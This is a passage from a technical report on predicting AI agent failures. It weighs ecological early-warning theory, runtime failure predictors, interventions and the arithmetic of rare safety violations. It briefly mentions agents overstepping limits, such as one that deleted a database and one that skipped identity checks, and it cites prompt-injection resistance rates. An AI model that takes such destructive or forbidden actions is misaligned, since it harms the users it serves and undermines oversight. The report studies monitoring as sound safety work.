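A change detector such as CUSUM can respond only after an agent's success rate has begun to fall. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for earlier signs, which appear while a lake or a forest still seems healthy. The best-known sign is that the system's fluctuations become larger and last longer. If agents behaved the same way, operators could use rising variance as a warning before average performance declined.

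### Critical slowing down

The theory concerns tipping points, where a small further change in conditions moves a system into a different state. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, give the example of an animal population that people harvest at an increasing rate. The population returns to its usual size after a bad year as long as the harvest stays below a critical rate, but it collapses once the harvest exceeds that rate. As the harvest approaches the critical rate, each recovery takes longer, which is called critical slowing down.

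Write *x*(*t*) for the system's distance from its resting state at time *t*. A simple model is

*x*(*t* + 1) = φ*x*(*t*) + noise

where φ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The noise has a mean of zero and a variance of σ², and is independent from step to step. Because the new noise is independent of *x*(*t*), the variances add:

Var(*x*(*t* + 1)) = φ² Var(*x*(*t*)) + σ²

Under steady conditions the variance is the same from one step to the next, so Var(*x*) = σ²/(1 − φ²). The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between one value and the next, is φ.

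| φ | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3σ² | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8σ² | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10.3σ² | 0.95 |

φ rises near a tipping point because small deviations shrink more slowly. Suppose a deviation changes at a rate of λ times its size. In a stable state λ is negative, so the deviation shrinks, and a share φ = *e*^λ of it remains after one unit of time. Le Penru and colleagues explain that at several common kinds of tipping point, gradual pressure moves λ towards zero. This moves φ towards 1, so variance and autocorrelation both rise.

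Rising variance alone is ambiguous. If φ stayed at 0.5 but the noise variance became 7.7 times as large, the variance of *x* would also rise from 1.3 to 10.3 times the original σ². The autocorrelation would stay at 0.5, so researchers usually look for a rise in both variance and autocorrelation.

### Whether agents meet the conditions

In this theory, variance rises because disturbances carry over from one moment to the next. If the refund agent starts every run with an empty memory, nothing carries over and φ is zero. Its run-to-run variance may still rise, but not because recovery has slowed. For pass-or-fail results, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. A fall in the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the variance from 0.09 to 0.25, but this rise adds no information beyond the fall itself. If the success rate drops below 0.5, the variance shrinks again while the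 agent gets worse.

The theory better fits an agent that keeps a memory between sessions, because one misleading note could affect several later decisions. Even then, we can infer a coming breakdown from rising variance only if the agent approaches the breakdown gradually, the transition is of a suitable kind, the noise is stable, and the measurement is tied to the part that is failing.

When a system approaches a breakdown gradually, an observer has time to measure its fluctuations at each stage. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, require the noise to be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery to be much faster than the change in conditions. A memory that fills up over hundreds of sessions might meet this requirement, but a new model version or an edited instruction doesn't, because it changes the agent in a single step.

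The kind of transition matters because not all systems break down under gradually increasing pressure. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that tip because conditions change too fast, because random fluctuations push them out of a stable state, or because of one large shock. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the models that sent nearly all their questions to one of two peers seemed to have two lasting states, but chance in the early rounds probably decided between them, rather than gradually increasing pressure. An agent that deletes a database in one command, as Replit's did, may not have approached a tipping point.

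The condition of stable noise often doesn't hold for agents. If customers start to send a wider range of claims, the refund agent's results may vary more even though the agent hasn't changed. Server load can also raise the autocorrelation, because runs during the same busy hour share some disturbances. An operator can reduce both problems by repeating fixed tasks at random times.

The last condition concerns what the operator measures. Suppose the failing part of an agent has the variances in the table, but the operator's measurement also includes unrelated fluctuations with a constant variance of 12σ². As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the failing part's variance grows almost eightfold, but the total rises only 67%, from 13.3σ² to 22.3σ². Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this kind of masking can delay a detectable signal until the system is very close to tipping, so the absence of a signal doesn't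 show that the system is safe. An overall success rate could mask the signal if only claims with two bookings were becoming unstable.

Even a clear signal doesn't show how much time is left before a breakdown. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) distinguishes how quickly a system recovers within its current state from how far it is from the point of escape.

### False alarms and missed transitions

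Systems that meet the theoretical conditions can still be hard to predict. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) studied the collapse of honeybee colonies. In its mathematical models, a colony shrinks as more foragers die and collapses at a critical death rate. Its recovery slows before the collapse. In simulations, the usual indicators all reached statistical significance with 10,000 days of data, or over 27 years. Beekeepers have far less data, and a colony also changes with the seasons.

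In temperature records from real hives, variance and autocorrelation sometimes showed the expected trend, but they were poor at separating the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one. Operators of AI agents usually have the average already, so variance is worth monitoring only if it improves the prediction.

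Operators also need to decide beforehand what counts as a false alarm. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for slowing in students' mathematics practice. Nearly 78% of the students with early signals later had a major change in their scores, so the paper argues that most of the apparent false alarms were real changes. But slowing doesn't show whether a change will be for better or worse. An operator who counted any major change as a breakdown would treat an alarm as correct even if the agent then improved.

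Short records make both kinds of mistake more likely. With *n* observations, the standard error of an estimated autocorrelation is about √((1 − φ²)/*n*). Suppose an operator compares two windows of 50 observations, and φ has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.16, so chance could easily produce a difference that large or hide a real one. To detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time, the standard used earlier, each window needs about 250 observations, and conditions must stay nearly constant within it. The variance also becomes harder to estimate as φ rises, which is when the estimate matters most. At φ = 0.95, successive values are so alike that 50 of them give about as much information on the variance as three independent ones.

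### Collapses that may have no precursor

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that an important class of systems collapses without any such warning. They consider a system that chooses among *N* options, and make three assumptions: it starts with some diversity, feedback strengthens the options that are already common, and the supply of novelty is limited. In their main model, the share of each option changes at every step according to

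new share = (1 − β) × share^α / (sum of all options' share^α) + β/*N*

Here α is the strength of the feedback and β is the amount of novelty. When α is above 1, the leading options gain. The β/*N* term adds a little back to every option.

Equal shares remain stable as long as α is below 1/(1 − β). With 50 options and β = 0.003, that threshold is 1.003. Just above it, one option's share rises to about 82% of the total, and the entropy of the shares drops from 3.91 to 1.18. Truong and Truong conclude that because the drop is sudden, variance and autocorrelation cannot be used to predict it. They exclude systems with linear feedback from this conclusion, because those systems lose diversity gradually.

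This conclusion doesn't follow from their calculation. They show that each step multiplies a small departure from equal shares by (1 − β)α. This factor plays the role of φ and reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. Recovery must therefore slow as α approaches the threshold, and with a little random noise the variance of the shares would also rise. Recovery can slow even before a sudden jump, as Le Penru and colleagues explain for a type of harvested population that also collapses abruptly.

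A narrower version of the claim is more plausible: an operator who monitors entropy could miss a signal that is visible in the options' shares. Entropy is at its maximum when all shares are equal, so small departures from equality hardly affect it. If one of the 50 options rises from 2% to 3%, its share grows by half, but the entropy falls only from 3.912 to 3.910.

Truong and Truong also apply the model to language models trained repeatedly on their own output, where α is 1 divided by the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, α is 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1.05 for β = 0.05. The system starts past the threshold, so a warning can't appear as it approaches. The exact results hold only for this family of update rules. A deployed agent with fixed weights doesn't retrain on its output, although an agent that keeps rereading its own notes might have similar feedback.

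### A system that rewrites its own instructions

Two studies of AI systems describe growing instability before or during a failure, though neither measured recovery times. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) provides a useful standard for judging them. An evaluator has to mark when the failure began, set the alarm threshold in advance at an acceptable error rate, and measure how long before the failure the alarm came.

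Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, studied Pythia, a system that improves its own instructions. One agent reads clinical notes and decides whether each mentions a symptom. Other agents repeatedly analyse the first agent's mistakes and rewrite its instructions. For each of three symptoms, the researchers started with only the symptom's name and ran seven iterations. They ran Llama 3.1 70B at temperature zero, using 200 notes for development and another 200 for validation.

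Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system finds, swung between 0 and 1 for "brain fog" after Covid. Only about six of the 200 validation notes (3%) mentioned this symptom. The system found none of them at iterations 3 and 6, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%, because answering "no" every time would be 97% accurate. At 95%, the system also wrongly flagged about four other notes.

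The swings in sensitivity were not shown to predict the first collapse. Only two measurements came before it, too few to show a trend in variance, and the instructions from iteration 2 performed best on the validation notes. More measurements preceded the second collapse, three iterations later, but the system had already failed once by then. Cagan and colleagues didn't define an alarm, so they couldn't count false alarms. Sensitivity also swung for the two more common symptoms without ever reaching zero, so an alarm based on swings might have gone off for those too.

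The usual indicators may also be wrong for systems that fail by overcorrecting. Cagan and colleagues describe a system that became too strict, then too lenient, then too strict again. In the simple model, overcorrection corresponds to a negative φ. At φ = −0.95 the variance is still 10.3σ², but the autocorrelation is −0.95, so an operator watching for a rise in autocorrelation would see it fall instead.

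One of the two responses to the instability that the study tested was a "guiding agent", which stepped in whenever an iteration failed to improve on the last one and told the system to try another direction. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a summary by the research group, describes the swings as getting worse, whereas the paper reports smaller swings on the development notes. The paper's results on the validation notes were still poor. For brain fog, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged notes that were flagged correctly, was 0.47 in development and 0 in validation.

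A "selector agent" instead let all seven iterations finish and chose the one with the best development score. This avoided the collapse and gave an F1 score of 0.25 for brain fog. But the agent chose iteration 1 for all three symptoms, so stopping there would have given the same results without running the later iterations. With so few positive cases, the development score was a poor guide for intervening or for choosing an iteration.

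### Training agents to use tools

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (January 2026) concerns an earlier stage, when developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. For each token, Microsoft calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the current model's probability and a reference model's, which is near zero when the two agree. Microsoft tracked the 95th percentile of the absolute value, so that the measure reflected the largest differences rather than the average.

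During training, this measure stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool results. The total loss, reward, entropy and average distance from the reference model showed no corresponding change.

Microsoft's explanation is that tool results put the model in situations that are unlikely under the reference model. The variance of the training updates depends on the average squared ratio of the two models' token probabilities. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.509 gives a squared ratio of 1.04, but raising it by the same amount from 0.001 to 0.010 gives a squared ratio of 100. A few tokens of the second kind can make training unstable while hardly affecting an average over all tokens. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth, which supports this explanation.

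According to Microsoft, the extreme values grew before the aggregate measures moved, and by the time those moved the problem was well advanced. But its post doesn't give the number of training steps between the two changes, and the company disclaims any "precise threshold ordering". The published experiments were short and small. Microsoft also doesn't report how many training runs had growing extreme values but no later failure, so a developer can't tell how often an alarm would be false. This matters in practice because the company has released software that issues live warnings based on such measures.

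Microsoft's measure describes the spread of probability ratios across tokens, not how slowly a system returns to its resting state, so it isn't evidence of critical slowing down either. It is more useful as a reason to measure tool-related steps separately, which addresses the masking problem that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen describe.

### Measuring recovery directly

Ecologists often have only one lake to study, so they have to use its natural fluctuations to infer how it recovers from a disturbance. An evaluator can copy an agent and disturb some of the copies on purpose. Suppose the refund agent has a memory that grows over months. The evaluator makes 800 copies of the agent, adds a misleading note about refunds to the memory of half of them, and gives all the copies the same later sessions. After each session, the evaluator compares how often the two groups approve a valid claim.

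φ is about 0.5 if the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 10 and then 5, and about 0.95 if it shrinks from 20 to 19 and then 18. With 400 copies in each group, the standard error of the gap is at most 3.5 points, so two sessions are enough to tell these cases apart.

Repeating the test as the memory grows would show whether recovery slows before the agent starts to fail and, if so, how many sessions before. The evaluator also needs comparison agents whose memory stays the same size. If one of these seems to recover more slowly but does not fail afterwards, the apparent slowing is a false alarm.

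## Predicting failure while a run is under way

If agents do recover more slowly before a breakdown, measuring recovery could warn an operator of one in the coming weeks. But an operator deciding whether to stop the refund agent before it pays needs a warning about the current run. The third premise of the early-warning argument requires such a warning, and disagreement between completed runs can't provide it because it can only be measured after those runs end. Several research teams have therefore built predictors that estimate how likely a run is to fail from the first part of its trajectory. Their AUROCs are often high, but most of that performance seems to come from recognising which tasks are hard rather than which runs are failing.

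### How the predictors work

The simplest predictors turn the steps so far into numbers, such as message length, the number of errors and how often the agent repeats an action. A classifier learns from finished runs which values tend to come before a failure. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one classifier to predict success and another to predict failure, and stops the run as soon as either classifier's confidence is high enough. On three benchmarks, this cut 13% to 26% of the steps and predicted the outcome correctly 89% to 97% of the time. EarlyEval is meant to make benchmarks cheaper to run, so it also uses features of the reference solution, which an operator doesn't have in deployment.

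*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) summarises many trajectories in an automaton, a map of which actions tend to follow which. The automaton has one state for each type of action, so an agent that has just looked up a booking is in the "look up booking" state, whatever it did before. Suppose that, from this state, agents read the policy in 990 of 1,000 earlier cases and paid immediately in the other ten. An immediate payment then has a surprise of −log₂(0.01) = 6.6 bits, while reading the policy has almost none. A classifier combines measures of surprise with other features, such as the error rate in each state.

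Given complete trajectories, this method reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 0.799 on runs of SWE-agent, a coding scaffold. Cho and colleagues also tested a simple alarm on SWE-agent that went off about a third of the way through a run on average. Its F1 score was 0.904. Flagging every run scored slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

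In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) predict failure with a small language model that reads the task description and the last eight steps of the run. They trained it on final outcomes and on the share of software tests that the unfinished code already passed. They also trained it on pairs of runs of the same task, one successful and one failed, to score the failed run as riskier. The model raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

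The team set the threshold so that the alarm would stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. In 500 test runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B, the published rates imply that the alarm stopped 67 runs, 51 of which would have failed. Stopping these runs early saved 20.4% of the tokens, compared with 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps.

A model's hidden states may indicate that a run will fail before its actions do. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict failure from the hidden state at the end of each action. It tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on TextCraft, a crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated shop. After one round of TextCraft, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86, while predictors based on simple features of behaviour were barely better than chance.

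Ruan and colleagues checked each run after each of the first six rounds. Each added check can stop more runs that would have succeeded. If two checks each let 98% of those runs continue, only 96% might pass both. They therefore chose the thresholds jointly, so that about 90% of successful runs pass every check. In the best cases, stopping runs early saved 60.2% of the generated tokens on TextCraft and 54.9% on WebShop.

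Guaranteeing a stricter target takes more data. If the true pass rate were only 0.99, *n* successful runs would all pass with probability 0.99^*n*. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at least 0.99 needs this probability to be below 0.05, which takes at least 299 successful runs, all of which must pass.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no recorded failures. It learns to predict the next step of healthy runs and accumulates its prediction errors with the CUSUM method. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, its AUROC for injected faults was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibration on the new model raised this to 0.885. Without recalibration, it did no better than chance on failures that arose naturally.

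### A predictor that never sees the run

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks to show how a predictor can perform well without examining individual runs. The same agent attempted two Django software tasks ten times each, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. The predictor scores each run by its task's failure rate, so every run of django-10914 gets 0.1 and every run of django-10973 gets 0.9.

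There are ten failed and ten successful runs, which make 100 pairs:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Higher score | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | failed run | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | successful run | 0 |
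| Total | | 100 | | 90 |

The AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. Within each task it is 0.50, because all ten runs of a task have the same score. The predictor would be useful for deciding which task to attempt, but not for deciding whether to stop a run already under way.

An AUROC calculated over runs of many tasks is called pooled AUROC. It splits exactly into two parts:

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × AUROC of all other pairs

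Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs are of the same task by the same model. It equals the number of failures times the number of successes for each task, summed over all tasks and divided by the total number of pairs. In the Django example, *w* is (9 + 9)/100 = 0.18. The other 82 pairs have an AUROC of 81/82, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.90.

With more tasks, *w* becomes tiny. In one set of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, with ten runs on each of 500 tasks, it is 0.00068. If a predictor went from guessing within tasks to ranking runs perfectly within them, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.00034. A published AUROC of 0.90 therefore contains almost no information about whether a predictor can recognise a failing run.

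### Tests on repeated runs

To measure within-task AUROC, the researchers needed tasks that the same model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They used four public collections of repeated runs:

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Model–task pairs with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | three Llama-3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 926 |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 1,741 |
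| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 500 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 203 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 174 |

LiveClawBench covers ten kinds of assistant work, and the other collections cover software tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained their own predictors on step features. They also rebuilt the automaton predictor from its published description, and their version came close to the original result on SWE-agent (0.806 against 0.799). For EarlyEval and Dubey's monitor, they used the released software.

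| Predictor | Collection | Point in the run | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate only | SWE-agent | before the start | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Features of the steps | SWE-agent | step 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Features of the steps | SWE-agent | step 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Features of the steps | SWE-rebench | steps 2 to 20 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Automaton | SWE-agent | step 1 | 0.565 | 0.507 |
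| EarlyEval | SWE-rebench | before the start | up to 0.72 | 0.500 |

After one step of a SWE-rebench run, EarlyEval's within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes of hidden states averaged 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. The probes could identify the software project almost perfectly, so they did detect real information, but it was mostly about the task. The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal of around 0.53.

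On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own difficulty and subject labels gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826 before the agent had done anything. The failure rate of a task's other runs gave 0.894, and adding the complete current trajectory raised this only to 0.923. The pattern probably extends beyond software. On τ²-bench, which covers customer service, a score based only on each task's failure rate had a pooled AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the subject area.

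### Checkpoints that leak the future

Some studies measure how early a predictor works by testing it after a fixed share of each run, a point that can be identified only once the run has ended. Cho and colleagues, for example, report that their features reach 92% of their full AUROC halfway through SWE-agent runs.

Testing a predictor at a fixed percentage of each run's length causes an error called look-ahead leakage, because the number of steps it sees depends on how long the run will eventually last. Suppose one run will succeed after 20 steps and another will fail after 100. At the 25% checkpoint, the predictor sees 5 steps of the first run and 25 of the second. Failed runs tend to be longer, so the number of visible steps is a clue to the outcome. An operator who looks at both runs after five steps doesn't have this clue.

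Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured how much the automaton predictor benefits from checkpoints set as a percentage of a run's final length, which isn't known while the run is under way. The predictor's AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed step where it had a similar amount of each run to work from. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614, so much of the apparent early warning came from knowing how long the run would last.

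Checkpoints at a fixed step cause a different problem, because runs that have already ended drop out of the comparison. AUROC might rise between step 1 and step 10 because the set of runs has changed. To avoid this, the researchers repeated the SWE-agent analysis on the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten steps. Within-task AUROC still rose from 0.509 at step 1 to 0.598 at step 10, so the signal does grow as a run proceeds.

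### Stronger models are harder to predict

Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.87, but the direction is fairly clear. The weakest model had a within-task AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. Each model has only about 29 tasks with both successful and failed runs, so the last two figures are consistent with guessing. On SWE-agent, the AUROC at step 10 likewise fell from 0.636 for the smallest Llama model to 0.569 for the largest.

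The models differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that capability is the cause. One plausible explanation is that weak models fail visibly, by repeating commands or ignoring error messages, while strong models more often fail by writing a reasonable-looking solution with a mistake in it. A predictor that works on a small open model may therefore be of little use on a frontier model.

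Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, tested seven more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Verified. After 20 steps, their predictors had a pooled AUROC of about 0.62, compared with 0.92 for a difficulty score based on how often 16 other models failed the task. Each model had attempted each task only once, so the researchers compared runs of the same task by different models. In these comparisons, model identity alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, while the predictors, which were not given the model's identity, reached 0.60 to 0.61. Adding the predictors' scores to task difficulty and model identity did not measurably improve prediction.

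These predictors were fairly simple and did not have the task description. Assunção also co-wrote the larger study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. But in repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção found that 42% of the variation in outcomes was between runs of the same task by the same model. Failures on tasks that a model can solve were therefore common, and the difficulty is recognising them early.

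### When stopping a run saves compute

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested whether predictors help an operator with a limited token budget. They replayed recorded runs instead of making new ones. At each turn, a policy picks an unsolved task and draws one of its recorded runs at random. The replay then subtracts the run's tokens from the budget and reveals the outcome. The aim is to solve as many different tasks as possible before the tokens run out.

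Choosing the right tasks made a large difference. With a budget of two million tokens on Qwen3.6's runs, a policy that worked through the tasks in rotation solved 53. A policy that started from Laguna's success rates and updated them as it went solved 162, and one given Qwen3.6's exact success rates would have solved 173. All policies that took token use into account were given each task's average in advance, which a real operator might not have.

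Stopping runs early didn't help. An automaton monitor could stop Laguna's runs after five steps, and only the tokens used up to that point were counted. Adding the monitor to the policy for choosing tasks changed the number solved by between −4.2 and −0.6 on 250 tasks, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Without that policy, stopping runs early did no better than working through the tasks in rotation.

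In simulations of monitors with different within-task AUROCs, stopping runs at step 5 began to help at an AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens and 0.93 with five million. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 at that step. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens, probably because a policy with a small budget chooses tasks that rarely fail, which leaves few runs worth stopping.

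These thresholds apply to saving compute, because the only loss from a failed run in the replay is the tokens it used. If failures also do damage, a much weaker monitor can be worthwhile. For example, an alarm that goes off in 30% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones has an AUROC of 0.55. If 20 of 100 runs would fail, the alarm stops 6 failing runs and 16 successful ones.

| Value, in successful runs | Failure wastes only tokens | Failure also does damage worth 4 successes |
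|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved, at 0.1 per stopped run | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Damage avoided in 6 failing runs | 0 | +24 |
| Successes lost | −16 | −16 |
| Net effect | −13.8 | +10.2 |

The same alarm is a bad way to save tokens but useful for preventing damage, provided it goes off before the damage occurs. AUROC doesn't measure that timing. An operator therefore can't use an AUROC of 0.84 as a safety standard for the refund agent, because a monitor that reaches 0.84 only after the agent has paid a refund can't prevent the payment.

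### Interventions that spoil good runs

In the work described so far, the only intervention was to stop the run. An operator may instead want to correct the agent and let it continue, but Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show that this can do more harm than good even when the predictor seems excellent. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure from each step. Its AUROC was 0.94 on steps from 21 tasks it had not seen in training. This figure pools steps from all the tasks, so much of it could come from the critic recognising which tasks were hard.

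When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning message. On HotpotQA, the model MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of questions correctly without interventions and 35% to 39% with them, depending on the method. Another model, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 percentage points with the same critic.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference by counting two kinds of change. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

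change in success rate = *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive when *p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*). Both *r* and *d* depend on the critic and also on how well the agent copes with being interrupted, which an AUROC doesn't measure.

An operator can estimate the three numbers with a small pilot. On 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The failure rate is above the threshold of 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%, so intervening should help slightly. In the full evaluation, the best method raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A pilot with so few successes gives only a rough estimate of *d*, so an operator close to the threshold would need a larger pilot.

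Shi and Assunção point out a related problem with retries. In the Django example, nine of the ten failures are runs of django-10973, where another attempt has about a 10% chance of success. The tenth is a run of django-10914, where another attempt would probably work. A predictor that detects hard tasks flags the nine and misses the one that a retry would probably fix. For a hard task, using a stronger model or asking a person makes more sense than retrying.

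Intervention is safer when the alarm depends on a visible error. Dubey's software recalculates totals from the agent's tool results and compares them with the agent's answer. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, although with that few runs the real false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. Dubey then resumed flagged runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This rescued 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply trying again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%. The check works only for tasks whose results software can recalculate, and only once the agent has produced an answer.

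### The case for the predictors

The results against runtime prediction come from the first few steps, when little evidence can be expected. Wang and colleagues suppress alarms until step 20. By then, within-task AUROC on SWE-agent had risen to 0.653, even with the simple features that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used. This is still well below 0.84, and the AUROC needed to save compute at step 20 is probably higher than that, because stopping later saves fewer tokens.

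Training on pairs of runs of the same task addresses the objection about difficulty more directly, because difficulty is the same for both runs. But the monitor was trained only partly on these pairs, and the published catch rates and savings still combine results from different tasks. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor only to rank runs of the same task, it reached 0.547 at step 5, hardly better than before.

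Wang and colleagues' restart experiment provides indirect evidence on what their monitor recognises. With a looser threshold, it stopped 194 of the 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, and the agent started each of those tasks again. In one version the agent started from nothing. In the other it could inspect the code changes from the stopped run and choose whether to use them. The published percentages imply these counts:

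| | Start from nothing | Old code changes available |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued, out of 114 failing runs | 23 | 33 |
| Lost, out of 80 successful runs | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain in successes | +1 | +26 |
| Success rate over all 500 runs (66.6% without restarts) | 66.8% | 71.8% |

Of 194 fresh attempts at the tasks from the stopped runs, 81 succeeded, compared with 80 of the original runs. Fresh attempts should have succeeded more often if the monitor had flagged runs that were going unusually badly, so it seems to have flagged mostly hard tasks, although chance could hide a gain of about a dozen runs. For the weaker model Qwen3.5-9B, starting again raised the success rate by up to 2.6 points, which fits the finding that weaker models' failures are easier to recognise.

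The restarts led to 26 more successes, but this gain came from keeping useful work and took 43.8% more tokens overall. A fair test would compare the restarts with other ways of using those tokens, such as a second attempt at randomly chosen tasks with the first attempt's code available.

Recognising hard tasks also has some value in itself. An operator who must attempt every task at least once can save tokens by abandoning the hardest ones partway through, although not starting them saves more if the operator is free to choose.

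The strong early results from Ruan and colleagues remain unexplained. They tested their probes on tasks that were not in the training data, but this doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, since a probe can learn to recognise hard tasks in general. But their models were small and their tasks were unlike software repair, so early failures may have been easier to detect. Their TextCraft data include eight runs of each task, and Wang and colleagues have eleven runs of each of their 100 test tasks. Calculating within-task AUROC at each step on these data would show how much of each predictor's performance comes from the run itself.

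## Rare safety violations and the decision to deploy

Runtime predictors learn from failed tasks, which are common enough to supply thousands of examples, but a developer may see a safety violation only once in a hundred runs, or never. The fourth premise of the early-warning argument was that instability also predicts these violations. To test that premise, or to decide about deployment without it, a developer first needs to know how much they can learn about a rare event from a limited number of runs.

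### One violation in a hundred runs

Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in one of 100 test runs. Discarding that run as an outlier makes sense only if it probably comes from a faulty measurement. Unless the log is wrong, the run shows something the agent does. At a rate of 1%, the agent would skip about 100 identity checks a day at an airline with 10,000 daily claims.

If an agent breaks a limit in a share *p* of runs, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in *n* runs is

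1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an agent commits a safety violation in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.366) of showing at least one violation, so it misses the problem 37% of the time. A developer who dismisses every violation as a fluke and repeats the test has a 75% chance of getting a clean set of 100 runs within three attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to attacks on an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, the model would withstand 100 in a row 81% of the time, but 1,000 only 12%. For another kind of attack, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

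A single violation in 100 runs proves that the behaviour exists but gives little information about how common it is. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

Even after 122 runs without a violation, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 2.4%. This is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have had a 5% chance, found by solving (1 − *p*)^122 = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

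| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |
| 0.001% or more | about 300,000 |

The last row is plausible, since an industrial safety standard cited by Rabanser and colleagues requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 0.001%.

### More situations or more repeats

These figures assume that every run has the same chance of a violation. Compare two agents that both break a limit in 1% of runs. Agent C does so at random, whatever the situation. Agent D always does so in one situation out of 100 and never in the others. An evaluator who can afford 100 runs, with situations drawn at random from a large pool, has these chances of seeing at least one violation:

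| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 100 situations, one run each | 63% | 63% |
| 10 situations, ten runs each | 63% | 10% |

An evaluator searching for violations should therefore prefer new situations to repeats. Repeats become useful once the evaluator finds a violation, because they show whether the agent breaks the limit every time or only occasionally.

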